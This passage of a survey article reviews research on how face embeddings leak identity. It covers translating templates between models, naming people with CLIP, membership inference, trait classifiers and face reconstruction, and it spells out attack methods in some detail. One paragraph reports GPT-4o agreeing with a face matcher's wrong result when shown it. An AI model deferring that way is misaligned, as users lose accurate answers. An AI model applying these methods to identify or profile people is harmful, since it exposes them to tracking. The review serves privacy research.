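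The matcher may also have lowered the scores. On VGGFace2-20, AdaFace reached only 31.5% with the matrix trained on one photograph per person, but about 89% with the neural network. AdaFace's embeddings are designed for direct comparison, and a matrix learned from 320 photographs could easily distort them. The matrix could equally have hidden some of the identity information in CLIP's embeddings. Comparing the unmodified embeddings on the same photographs would show whether the matrix lowered the scores.

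The four authors work for Persona, an identity verification company. Such a company would benefit from being able to search customers' images with embeddings that reveal little about identity, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the work. The authors say they intend to release their code.

### The face or the background

A general-purpose model could match two photographs of a person because the clothes or the room are the same. To test this, George and colleagues cropped VGGFace2 photographs so that the face filled a third of each picture. They then blurred either the face or a ring of equal area around it, and measured which blur changed the similarity of two pictures more. Blurring the face had the larger effect for the face recognition models, while the two blurs had almost the same effect for the general-purpose models.

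In another test, they used face-swapping software to replace the face in each photograph with another person's. They compared the original with this altered copy and with a second photograph of the original person in a different place. The face recognition models placed the original closer to the second photograph, while the general-purpose models placed it closer to the altered copy, even when only a little of the background was visible.

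This test is hard for any model that represents the whole picture, because the altered copy keeps the original's clothes, background and most of the hair. It shows that the background outweighs the face when the two conflict, but an embedding could still contain enough information about the face to match people when the backgrounds differ.

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested how cropping out the background affects face matching. They compared all possible pairs of LFW photographs, including 87 million pairs of different people, at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. The large CLIP model had a true match rate (TMR) of 63.5% on tight crops of the face and 70.7% on the full pictures, which included hair, shoulders and some of the scene. OpenCLIP's TMR rose more, from 65.0% to 81.7%. BLIP-2's rose from 78.9% on tight crops to 82.0%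 on moderately wider ones, but fell to 41.9% on the full pictures.

Hair and background therefore help most of these models, but the greater part of their matching ability on LFW survives a tight crop. (ArcFace reacts in the opposite way. It fell from 98.9% on tight crops to 32.9% on full pictures, since its training used only tight crops.)

### Why the results differ

CLIP's TMR is 92% in one set of experiments and below 20% in another. The later paper by Sony and colleagues makes it possible to trace most of the gap, because it uses the large CLIP model at the FMR that George and colleagues aimed for:

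| Test | FMR | CLIP's TMR |
|---|---:|---:|
| LFW, standard pairs | 1 in 100 | 91.7% |
| LFW, all pairs, tight crops | 1 in 10,000 | 63.5% |
| WebFace photographs of 50,000 people, tight crops | 1 in 10,000 | 30.9% |
| CelebA-20 | about 1 in 10,000 | 16–20% |

The first drop, of 28 percentage points, comes mainly from the stricter threshold and partly from the tighter crops. The next drop, of 33 points, comes from the more varied photographs in WebFace. Background cues seem to matter less, since CLIP did well on tight crops of LFW.

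The last step may come partly from the version of CLIP used. George and colleagues name one of the smallest versions in their reconstruction tests and probably used it throughout. In the age tests, that version matched 39.4% of pairs five years apart, while the largest matched 64.4%. The learned matrix and the imprecise threshold could explain the rest. The two groups largely agree about DINOv2, which did badly in every face-matching test either group ran.

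On IJB-B, however, the large CLIP model had a TMR of 86.5% at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, not far below AdaFace's 94.4%. The IJB-B protocol can pool several images or video frames of a person into one entry, which averages out differences in pose and lighting. So someone who holds many CLIP embeddings of each person could probably match people much more accurately than in the CelebA-20 tests.

All these collections consist mainly of celebrities and other public figures. The 80 people in each of George and colleagues' test groups were new to the attacker's matcher, but CLIP's training data may well have contained captioned photographs of them. CLIP could score lower on private people, whose names and faces seldom appear together on the web.

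### From a family album to a city

CLIP matches faces well enough to sort a family album by person. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, comparing a new photograph with one picture of each of 20 people produces about 0.2 false matches on average. If the photographs are as easy as those in LFW, CLIP finds the right person about nine times in ten. It would do much worse with photographs taken decades apart. DINOv2 would miss most matches even among recent photographs.

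Someone with a stolen CLIP embedding could also search for the person it came from among the staff of a 200-person firm. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, such a search would almost never produce a false match. CLIP's results on WebFace and LFW suggest that between a third and two thirds of these searches would find the right employee.

But a search of a million people would return about ten strangers even at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. At that setting, Sony and colleagues measured a TMR of 24.4% for CLIP and 37.6% for BLIP-2 on the WebFace photographs, compared with 98.3% for AdaFace. An investigator who could rule out strangers by other means might still get a lead from one CLIP search in four. On IJB-B, the large CLIP model reached a TMR of 49.5% at the stricter FMR of 1 in a million, compared with 72.6% for AdaFace.

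An operator can also combine a general-purpose model with a face recognition model. Adding BLIP-2's similarity scores to AdaFace's raised the TMR on IJB-B from 72.6% to 83.3% at an FMR of 1 in a million. General-purpose embeddings evidently contain some information about a person that a face recognition model misses.

### Putting a name to a face

CLIP can suggest a name for a face without any reference photograph. The user embeds the picture with CLIP's image network and, for each name on a list, embeds a sentence such as "a photo of Angela Merkel" with its text network. CLIP's answer is the name whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. An attacker who steals a CLIP embedding needs only the public text network and a list of names, whereas with ArcFace alone the attacker would need named photographs for comparison.

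CLIP's developers had already noted in 2021 that the model could name celebrities in the CelebA collection, as *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) recounts. They had not trained it to name people, but it learned names from captions, just as it learned the words for dogs and bridges.

A model can learn to connect a face with a name only if the two appear together in its training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues used this to test what the data contained.

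### Finding out whether a person was in the training data

Suppose an actor wants to know whether a company trained its model on photographs of her. She collects 30 photographs of herself and a list of 1,000 names that includes her own. She also writes 21 sentence patterns, such as "a photo of …" or "… at a gala". She fills in the first pattern with each name and records which name the model matches best to each photograph. The name matched most often across the 30 photographs is the result for that pattern. She repeats this for the other 20 patterns.

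If z*ᵢ is the answer for pattern i, her score is the number of patterns that produce her real name:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{21}\mathbf{1}(z_i^*=z_{\text{real}})$$

The attack classifies her as present in the training data if S is at least a threshold τ. Hintersdorf and colleagues set τ to 1, so one correct pattern is enough. The actor does not need access to the model's internals if she can submit images and text and learn which text fits best.

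The researchers first attacked OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. They searched the captions to check who was in it and had trouble finding celebrities who were not. All 507 people they took from a standard celebrity dataset were in it, and of 18 European actors they then looked up, only eight were absent. The final test used those eight and 144 people who each appeared in the data fewer than 300 times. The attack detected at least 69% of the people who were in the data and flagged none of the eight who were not. In the largest model, it detected about three in five of those with 25 to 50 pictures.

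In a second experiment, the researchers controlled who was in the training data. They started from Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million images whose captions replace names with words like "actor". They added photographs of 100 celebrities, with captions naming them, left out another 100 celebrities, and trained 18 models with different numbers of photographs per person. With 75 photographs each, the attack detected more than 95% of the included celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. With ten photographs each, it detected about two thirds. With only one photograph each, it still detected 24.9% in one of the models.

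Larger models leaked more on LAION-400M. The share of included people exposed was about 12 percentage points higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect a general trade-off between a model's power and the privacy of its training data, but model size made no noticeable difference in their controlled experiment.

The attack is interesting because of its low rate of false alarms, but the evidence for that rate is uneven. Eight people are too few to establish it, since zero false alarms out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The 100 people left out of the controlled experiment provide much better evidence.

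Hintersdorf and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to name someone correctly by luck. The chance of picking the right name from 1,000 is 1 in 1,000 for one photograph, and close to zero for most of 30 photographs. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, but they all show the same face, so a model that wrongly links the face with a name in one photograph is likely to do so in the next.

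The choice of candidate names also matters. The experiments combined common American first names and surnames. A German actor's name would stand out among these, and a model might choose it because something in the photograph looks German. In describing their method, the authors suggest using candidate names that are culturally similar to the real one.

### The attack as evidence of unauthorised training

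Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that people use the attack to check companies' claims about their training data, demand deletion under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and provide evidence in court. The idea has some appeal because outsiders usually can't inspect a company's data.

A claimant would need more than a positive result, which indicates only that the model links the person's name with their face. It doesn't identify the photograph or show whether the company had permission to use it. The result could also be a false alarm. If 1,000 people who were not in the data took the test, a false-alarm rate of 1.8% would give about 18 of them a positive result. Raising τ or using more names would reduce that number, but with a higher τ the test would also miss more people who were in the data.

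A negative result proves very little, because the attack missed about three in four people with one photograph in the controlled experiment. The attack also can't detect photographs that carried no name, so it does not apply to DINOv2, which learned without text.

The experiments involved only celebrities and other people of public interest, because the researchers did not want to intrude on anyone else. Most people who might want to use the attack are not famous, so their situation is closest to that of the celebrities with one or a few photographs in the controlled experiment. However, a commercial training set may be more than 100 times as large as the one in that experiment.

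### Chat models that accept images

A chat model that accepts images combines an image network with a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, uses CLIP's image network. In the first benchmark by Sony and colleagues, its embeddings matched faces on LFW as well as the large CLIP model's did, with a TMR of 91.7% for both. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel showed the complete chat model pairs of LFW photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The embeddings contained identity information that did not reach the answers, so a chat model that answers badly may still produce embeddings that a thief could use.

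The best of the 27 open chat models in that study, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% accuracy over six test sets, compared with 97.3% for a face recognition model. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly judged 93.3% of LFW pairs but only 66.0% of pairs of photos taken 30 years apart. Its accuracy also varied by ethnicity, from 76.7% on faces labelled Caucasian to 60.4% on faces labelled African. Dataset licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models.

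In their second paper, Sony and colleagues tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4. They gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of LFW photographs, half of which AdaFace had misclassified. When asked neutrally whether the two faces belonged to one person, GPT-4o was right every time. When the question included AdaFace's result and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o was right about only 16 of the 100 pairs AdaFace had misclassified. An operator who uses a chat model to check a match should therefore not give it the face recognition system's result first.

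The researchers then chose 4,000 harder pairs, made up of 2,000 of the same person that AdaFace had scored low and 2,000 of different people that it had scored high. GPT-4o classified 74.5% of them correctly, or 78.8% excluding the 221 pairs it declined to score. Grok-4 classified only 58.6% correctly, because it accepted most of the pairs of different people as matches. AdaFace scored 42%, but the selection guaranteed a poor result. On a broader sample of about 24,500 pairs, combining either chat model's scores with AdaFace's brought no improvement. The chat models in these matching tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

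A model can name a person only if it has learned who they are, and results vary widely. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each, Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four and Lionel Messi in none. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, can name some public figures from the face alone. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) included named people in its test only if Kimi-K3 could identify their portraits without any surrounding scene.

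A model can also name someone by recognising a famous picture instead of the face. Bao and colleagues replaced the faces of public figures in well-known photographs with artificial ones, then asked 36 models who was in each picture. Some models still named the original person in as many as 72.7% of their answers, and Kimi-K3 did so in 62.1%. A model that names a president in a historic photograph may therefore be relying on background details such as a balcony or flags, which would not help it name a stranger in a snapshot.

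Models may also decline to answer. *MMPB* (2025) reports that GPT-4o can respond "Unknown" when asked whether a particular person is in a photograph, even after receiving a labelled picture of that person. The paper includes an explanation, apparently written by GPT-4o itself, that attributes this to safety training, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence. GPT-4o answered all 200 of Sony and colleagues' neutral questions about LFW pairs. The wording may explain the difference, since the first task is to find a known person and the second is only to compare two unnamed faces.

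Researchers have begun to measure refusals separately from errors. *MultiPriv* (2025), a set of privacy tests that includes re-identifying people, uses an automatic evaluator to flag refusals. *PriCBMs* (2026) compares models hosted on a company's servers with models that users run themselves. The models had to label the kinds of private information in a picture, which is less sensitive than naming someone. The hosted models often refused, while the locally run ones answered for every image. If requests to name people follow the same pattern, refusals will stop customers of a hosted service but not someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi-K3.

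## Experiments on translating one model's face embeddings into another's

Two face recognition models produce very different embeddings for the same photograph, so an embedding from one is normally useless in a system built on the other. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. If the embeddings are incompatible, an operator that suffers a leak could make the stolen embeddings useless by switching to a new model. If a simple calculation can convert one model's embeddings into another's, switching helps much less. A thief could then also convert face embeddings into those of general-purpose models such as CLIP, which can match pictures with descriptions and names.

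### Replacing a stolen template

*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (Bhatta, King and Bowyer, 2025) argues that a thief who breaks into a database steals templates, not faces, and that the operator can replace a template by running a different model on a photograph of the same person. The paper disputes the reasoning of the Illinois legislators who passed the state's biometric privacy law, which was that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biometrics.

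This requires a supply of models that are equally accurate and mutually incompatible. Bhatta and colleagues trained ten models for each of three network designs: ResNet-18 and ResNet-100, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across the picture, and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. All ten models of a design had the same training photographs, objective (ArcFace's) and settings, so they differed only because of the randomness of training.

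The convolutional copies differed little from one another in accuracy. Over five standard tests, the ResNet-100 models averaged 97.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The transformers varied more, averaging 96.95% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Bhatta and colleagues consider transformers less suitable because a customer who switched models might get a noticeably worse one.

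They then embedded two portraits of the same person, each with a different copy of the model, and computed the cosine similarity. For all 45 pairs of the ten models, even the highest same-person score fell below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which was 0.38 for one of the models. A matcher using the new model would therefore have rejected every thief who submitted a customer's old template.

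In the proposed scheme, the operator keeps several models ready and records which model each customer uses. After a leak, it assigns the affected customers to a fresh model and computes new templates for them, leaving other customers' templates unchanged. This requires a photograph of each affected customer, either archived or newly taken.

We should expect low cosines between copies, however, even if all ten models learned the same thing. ArcFace's training objective depends only on the angles between embeddings and centres. Rotating them all together about the origin leaves those angles unchanged, so training favours no particular orientation. Two copies could arrange people identically and still have embeddings of the same person that point in unrelated directions. Bhatta and colleagues compared only the raw embeddings and did not test whether a rotation would line them up.

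### Finding the rotation

Suppose model B arranges faces exactly as model A does, but rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. A thief has Alice's old template from model A, (0.6, 0.8). Her bank has switched to model B, which gives (−0.6, 0.8) for a new photograph of her. The cosine between the two is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, too low to pass a threshold of 0.38.

The thief also has two photographs of strangers that both models have embedded. Model A embeds the first as (1, 0) and the second as (0, 1), while model B embeds them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These two pairs of embeddings are enough to translate any other embedding from model A to model B. Alice's old template becomes 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6), and its cosine with her new one is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

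With real models, the fit is never exact, so the attacker looks for the matrix with the smallest total error. Put the embeddings of n photographs from model A in the rows of a matrix X, and those from model B in the same order in Y, after subtracting each model's average embedding. Least squares gives the linear map

$$W=\arg\min_W\|XW-Y\|^2=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where ‖XW − Y‖² is the total squared error. The matrix W may stretch and skew the space as well as turn it. Procrustes alignment minimises the same error but allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every angle. Its solution is

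$$W=UV^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The right-hand equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation or reflection. Procrustes alignment drops the stretch, so it is less flexible than least squares and can work with fewer examples. A computer finds either solution in seconds.

### How well translation works

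*Canonical Face Embeddings*, by McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), reported evidence against incompatibility four years before Bhatta and colleagues published. It tested ten public face recognition models that differed in training data, network design or training objective. At an FMR of 1 in 100 on IJB-C, the average TMR was 96% for comparisons between embeddings from the same model. For embeddings from two different models, it was 95% after a linear map and 91% after a rotation.

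In April 2026, Rubab and colleagues replied to Bhatta and colleagues. Their main tests used ten frontal photographs of each of 500 celebrities from the CFP dataset. They fitted the matrix on 350 people and tested it on the other 150. In the identification test, they translated a photograph's embedding from one model and searched for the most similar embedding from the other. Translating from ArcFace to AdaFace raised rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person, from 0.6% to 98.5%.

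They ran the same tests on pairs of general-purpose models. The table gives results on CFP with Procrustes alignment. KPRPE is a transformer-based face recognition model, the model listed as ViT is a transformer trained to classify objects, and InternVL3 is a chat model that accepts images.

| Translation | Rank-1 before | Rank-1 after | TMR after, at an FMR of 1 in 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 0.6% | 98.5% | 68.4% |
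| AdaFace to KPRPE | 0.8% | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| BLIP-2 to LLaVA | 0.6% | 98.6% | 91.6% |
| CLIP to ALIGN | 0.2% | 94.6% | 57.3% |
| DINOv2 to ViT | 0.8% | 81.6% | 15.5% |
| SAM to InternVL3 | 0.7% | 11.5% | 5.6% |

Least squares gave similar results for most pairs but did much better for SAM, with a rank-1 accuracy of 63.6%.

The rank-1 figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Rubab and colleagues do not say that they removed the query's own photograph from the gallery. If it stayed in, a search could succeed by finding the other model's embedding of the same photograph, which is easier than recognising the person in a different one. The TMR is a more reliable measure of whether translation preserves identity.

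The TMR for ArcFace and AdaFace was low, at 68.4%, in large part because the CFP photographs are hard to match even without translation. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives the average and spread of ArcFace's own scores on CFP. If those scores follow a bell curve, ArcFace alone would accept only about 78% of same-person pairs at that FMR, so translation lowered the TMR by roughly ten percentage points. On LFW, the translated embeddings reached a TMR of 96.7%.

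The general-purpose models also seem to match faces nearly as well after translation. Embeddings translated from CLIP to ALIGN had a TMR of 53.6% on LFW. Sony and colleagues had measured 50.7% for ALIGN on its own, though with different pairs of photographs. DINOv2 does badly after translation because it is poor at matching faces even without translation.

At a stricter false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the true match rate fell below 15% for most pairs of general-purpose models. Among the models that McNeely-White and colleagues tested, the most accurate kept a high true match rate at this setting, while some of the weaker ones did not. Translated face templates could therefore link the customer lists of a gym and a pharmacy quite well. These tests do not show how well translated templates would work in a search of a million people.

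A matrix fitted on one set of photographs also works on others, at least for face recognition models. Rubab and colleagues fitted matrices on CFP and applied them to LFW, where rank-1 accuracy averaged 95.2% for face recognition models. For general-purpose models it averaged 39.2%, compared with 72.7% when they both fitted and tested the matrices on CFP.

Rubab and colleagues tested public models with different training data, objectives or designs, rather than the retrained copies that Bhatta and colleagues had made. Copies that share all three should be easier to align, and it would be surprising if a rotation failed on them.

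### Whether the need for examples saves the scheme

To fit the matrix, the attacker needs the same photographs embedded by both models, but doesn't need to know who is in them. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted rotations to 11,856 paired embeddings, but many combinations of models did almost as well with only 256.

A bank that trains its own model, runs it on its own server and never releases an embedding gives outsiders no pairs, so replacing a template works against them as Bhatta and colleagues describe. The bank also has to hide its similarity scores. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, well-trained models largely preserve the distances between faces, so an attacker can use scores from an unknown model to locate a face in the embedding space of a model they own.

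An insider, or a thief who breaks in twice, is in a much better position. Suppose the second break-in exposes the new templates of 300 customers whose old templates the thief already has. The thief can match old to new by account number, fit a matrix to the 300 pairs, and use it to translate the old template of every other customer who has moved to the same new model. A leak of 300 new passwords, by contrast, would not reveal any other customer's password. The 300 pairs are enough if the bank computed the old and new templates from the same photographs. If the photographs differ, the pairs are noisier and the thief needs more of them.

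McNeely-White and colleagues did something similar with models and photographs they could not access. Two participants in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA gave them face embeddings labelled with random identifiers, using the same identifier for embeddings of the same image. These shared identifiers were enough to fit a linear map between the two unknown models, and the researchers could then match faces they had never seen.

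Attackers may eventually be able to translate embeddings without paired examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method that learns to translate between text models from unpaired embeddings. In two of its tests, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one 95% and 99% of the time. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) extends translation without pairs to models of different kinds of data. Neither paper includes tests on face templates, which differ from text embeddings in ways that could make the task easier or harder.

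Bhatta and colleagues' claim therefore holds only while the new model's embeddings stay secret, and it applies only to logins. A new template stops a thief from using Alice's old one at her bank, but the old one still describes her face. Anyone who has the old model can still compare the old template with named photographs.

### Searching face templates with words

In September 2026, Rubab and colleagues used the same technique to connect face recognition models to general-purpose ones. The sources were ArcFace and AdaFace, both convolutional, and two transformers, KPRPE and a version of AdaFace called AdaFace-ViT. The targets for text were CLIP and two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP. If a is a face embedding, its translation is

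$$\tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W+\mu_c$$

where μ_a and μ_c are the average embeddings of the two models and W is the least-squares matrix. The researchers left every model unchanged and used no labels to fit W.

In this case, the necessary pairs are easy to get if the stolen templates came from a public face recognition model. CLIP is also public, so the thief can compute both embeddings in each pair from any collection of face photographs.

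Rubab and colleagues compared each translation with three alternatives. One was the target model's own embedding of the photograph, which shows roughly how well the task can be done. The others were the untranslated face embedding and a face embedding multiplied by a random matrix.

The researchers first searched a gallery of translated face templates with phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "an old person". They embedded each phrase with CLIP's text network and ranked the templates by similarity to that embedding. They scored each ranking by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant faces rank nearer the top. On UTKFace, a collection labelled by age, sex and ethnicity, CLIP's own embeddings scored 0.767, translated AdaFace-ViT embeddings 0.765 and translated ArcFace embeddings 0.733. Untranslated and randomly transformed embeddings scored under 0.3.

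More detailed queries, such as one for a smiling young woman with blond hair, also worked. On 22 queries of the celebrity dataset CelebA, CLIP scored 0.555, translated AdaFace-ViT embeddings 0.542 and translated ArcFace embeddings 0.457, against about 0.2 for the two controls. Someone who stole a database of face templates could therefore find the older men with glasses, for example, without seeing a photograph or training a classifier for those traits.

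### Producing a likeness

Some image generators produce a picture from a CLIP embedding. Rubab and colleagues fed translated face embeddings to two of them, Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable unCLIP, and compared the results with the original photographs. They used CLIP to judge seven traits in each picture, including sex, age band, glasses, beard and baldness. The generated pictures matched the originals on 76% to 83% of these traits. The match was 83% to 87% for pictures generated from the original photograph's own CLIP embedding, and 58% to 63% for the two controls.

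The generated pictures broadly resemble the person but would not pass as them. On CFP, two real photographs of the same person have an average ArcFace similarity of 0.49, while photographs of two different people average 0.08. The generated pictures scored between 0.045 and 0.082 against their originals, no better than a stranger's photograph would. Rubab and colleagues attribute this mainly to the generators, because even pictures made from the photograph's own CLIP embedding scored only 0.10 to 0.11. Dedicated reconstruction networks recover more of the identity, but an attacker has to train one for each face recognition model.

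### Naming people without a photograph of them

CLIP can name some people from a photograph, which makes identity inference possible. Rubab and colleagues tested whether it can also name people from a translated face template. The candidates were all 500 CFP celebrities, and the templates belonged to the 150 who were not used to fit the matrix. A random guess would be right 0.2% of the time.

In a harder test, the list of names covered only half of the people, and the system had to name those on the list and reject everyone else. The last two columns give the share of listed people that it accepted and named correctly, with the threshold set so that it wrongly accepted 1% or 10% of the photographs of unlisted people.

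| Embedding given to CLIP | Right name first | Right name in top ten | Named at 1% false alarms | Named at 10% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP's own | 88.7% | 96.0% | 55.5% | 83.7% |
| AdaFace-ViT, translated | 63.0% | 92.0% | 25.9% | 61.5% |
| KPRPE, translated | 61.0% | 91.6% | 24.6% | 57.1% |
| AdaFace, translated | 17.0% | 52.3% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| ArcFace, translated | 16.7% | 54.1% | 6.2% | 20.1% |
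| ArcFace or AdaFace, untranslated | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Embeddings from transformers revealed people's names far more often than those from convolutional models. To check whether the network design was responsible, Rubab and colleagues tested a convolutional model trained with the same objective and photographs as AdaFace-ViT. The correct name ranked first 24.7% of the time for the convolutional model, compared with 63.0% for AdaFace-ViT. CLIP's image network is also a transformer, and the researchers suggest that translation between two transformers preserves more of what distinguishes one person from another. They have tested too few models to say whether this holds in general.

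Longer lists of names made the task only somewhat harder. When the list grew from 500 to 4,000 names, KPRPE's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.5% and ArcFace's from 16.7% to 10.8%.

The harder test is closer to what a thief with a stolen database would face, because most customers are not famous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 customers are celebrities on the thief's list. With AdaFace-ViT templates and a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of the other customers, the thief would get about 26 correct names and 99 wrong ones for customers who aren't on the list. The thief would need other information, such as a city or a date of birth, to tell which names were correct.

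Accuracy also depends heavily on how much CLIP has seen of the person. Rubab and colleagues used the number of photographs a person has in LFW as a rough measure of exposure on the web:

| Photographs of the person in LFW | CLIP's own embedding | KPRPE, translated |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% | 22.1% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% | 28.9% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| 51 or more | 87.1% | 95.2% |

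Few people have more than 50 photographs in LFW, so the last row includes only a handful of very famous people. That may be why the translation appears to outperform CLIP's own embedding there. Even the people with one photograph had appeared in the news. Someone who has never been named in a caption on the web is not at risk from this method, because CLIP has not learned to link a name to their face.

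Comparing a stolen template directly with named photographs is far more reliable, but translation lets the thief start with only a list of names. If the templates come from a transformer, the thief can also reuse a translation matrix fitted on other people's pictures. KPRPE's naming accuracy on LFW was 25.4% with a matrix fitted on LFW and 25.3% with one fitted on CFP. With the same change of matrix, ArcFace's accuracy fell from 12.4% to 4.9%.

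### Guessing traits from a template

Training a classifier on the templates is a more direct way to infer traits than text search. Terhörst and colleagues did this for 113 attributes in *Beyond Identity* (2020), using two public face embeddings, and predicted up to 74 of them accurately. Some of the easiest to predict were traits such as hairstyle, beard and accessories, which a face recognition model ought to ignore because they change between photographs.

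The models were not trained to record attributes such as sex and ethnicity, but training is likely to preserve them because they hardly vary between one person's photographs and help to tell people apart. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that such attributes influence where FaceNet and ArcFace place people relative to one another, and that changeable traits like a smile affect how one person's photographs are arranged within that person's cluster.

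In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier to identify sex and ethnicity from ArcFace embeddings of VGGFace2 images, then tested them on different people from other datasets. The best classifier identified sex with 96.0% accuracy (chance is 50%) and ethnicity with 90.0% accuracy across four groups (chance is 25%). They averaged the accuracy over the groups, so a classifier gained nothing by always guessing the largest one.

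It matters that the people were different, because if the attacker's examples include the person whose template they are studying, a classifier can recognise that person and return the attributes already recorded for them. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* reports higher figures for ArcFace on CelebSet: 98.1% for sex, 98.8% for ethnicity and 87.7% for age in four bands. But CelebSet has only 80 people, and they probably appear in both the training and the test photographs, since the same experiments also measure how often ArcFace identifies them. About 80% of the photographs are of white people, so a classifier could score about 80% for ethnicity by labelling everyone white, without using the embedding.

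The kind of classifier also matters a lot. When Öztürk and colleagues predicted the sex of people in IJB-C from their embeddings, they got 65.1% with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted entries of the embedding, and 95.8% with a neural network. An operator that tested its templates only with the linear classifier would badly underestimate the leak. Testing some defences this way has the same problem, because they hide a trait from linear classifiers but not from neural networks.

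This result seems to conflict with the text searches, in which a linear map made ArcFace templates searchable by sex and age. The choice of photographs may explain the difference. Rubab and colleagues got their score of 0.733 by fitting the matrix on UTKFace and searching other pictures from the same collection. When they fitted it on CelebA instead, ArcFace's score on UTKFace dropped to 0.365, not far above the 0.279 of a random matrix. Öztürk and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another. Linear methods may therefore pick up patterns in ArcFace embeddings that hold only within one collection, while a neural network finds patterns that also hold in others. KPRPE's templates did better after the change of collection, scoring 0.610, so a thief who holds templates from a transformer may not need any labelled examples.

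## Experiments on rebuilding faces from embeddings

Rubab and colleagues tried general-purpose image generators, which produced only a loose likeness from a translated face template. Methods designed for reconstruction do much better. In the best 2026 tests, the model that produced a template accepts nearly every face rebuilt from it. Success rates fall, sometimes to under 10%, when a different model compares the rebuilt face with other photographs of the person.

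### Why an embedding is enough

An embedding doesn't contain a picture, but anyone who can run the model can check whether a candidate picture has the right embedding. Reconstruction is then a search for an image p whose embedding F(p) matches the stolen embedding e. Zhmoginov and Sandler wrote the problem as

$$p^*=\arg\min_p\;\big[d(F(p),e)+R(p)\big]$$

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and R is a penalty for pictures that don't look like faces.

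The penalty is necessary because many different pictures have almost the same embedding. FaceNet reduces a picture of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) to an embedding of 128. Most of the pictures that match a given embedding are noise or scattered fragments of faces. Suppose a model reduced each three-pixel picture to its average brightness. Then (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0, 0.5) would all give 0.5. Someone who knows that neighbouring pixels of skin usually have similar brightness would choose the first.

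Zhmoginov and Sandler's penalties encoded simple knowledge of this kind. One favoured smooth pictures, and another favoured pictures that resembled a "guiding image", such as a cartoon or an average of many faces. If the guiding image showed someone of a different sex or nationality from the target, the reconstruction sometimes looked like the guiding image with a few of the target's features.

Stronger smoothing also moved a picture's embedding further from the target but made the person easier to recognise. The closeness of the match between embeddings is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a picture looks like the person.

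Most later methods replace these hand-written penalties with a generator G, a network that has learned from thousands or millions of photographs to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic face. The attacker searches over z instead of over pixels:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;d(F(G(z)),e)$$

The reconstruction is G(z*). Nearly every candidate is now a face, so the search no longer ends in noise. The generator also fills in whatever is missing from the embedding, such as the lighting and background, so a sharp, lifelike picture is no evidence that the likeness is accurate.

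### From pixel searches to pretrained generators

Zhmoginov and Sandler needed access to the network's internals, but *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) used only the similarity scores that a system returns. Such searches are slow. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reports 20,000 similarity queries for each reconstructed image.

An attacker can avoid running a new search for every face by training a decoder. The attacker runs a large collection of photographs through the target model, then trains a second network, the decoder, to turn the resulting embeddings back into the photographs. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) did this for FaceNet in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, using a decoder called NbNet. They used artificial faces to get enough training examples, and they needed only to query FaceNet,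 without access to its internals.

In one experiment on the privacy risk, faces rebuilt from templates were used to search a gallery of 994 portraits from the FERET collection. When the templates came from those same portraits, the right person came first in 96.58% of searches. When the templates came from a second set of portraits with different expressions, the figure was 92.84%, compared with 98.89% for the real photographs. For two sets that also involved ageing, the rebuilt faces matched the right person first in 86% and 88% of searches. FaceNet did all the matching, so these results don't show whether another system would have found the same people.

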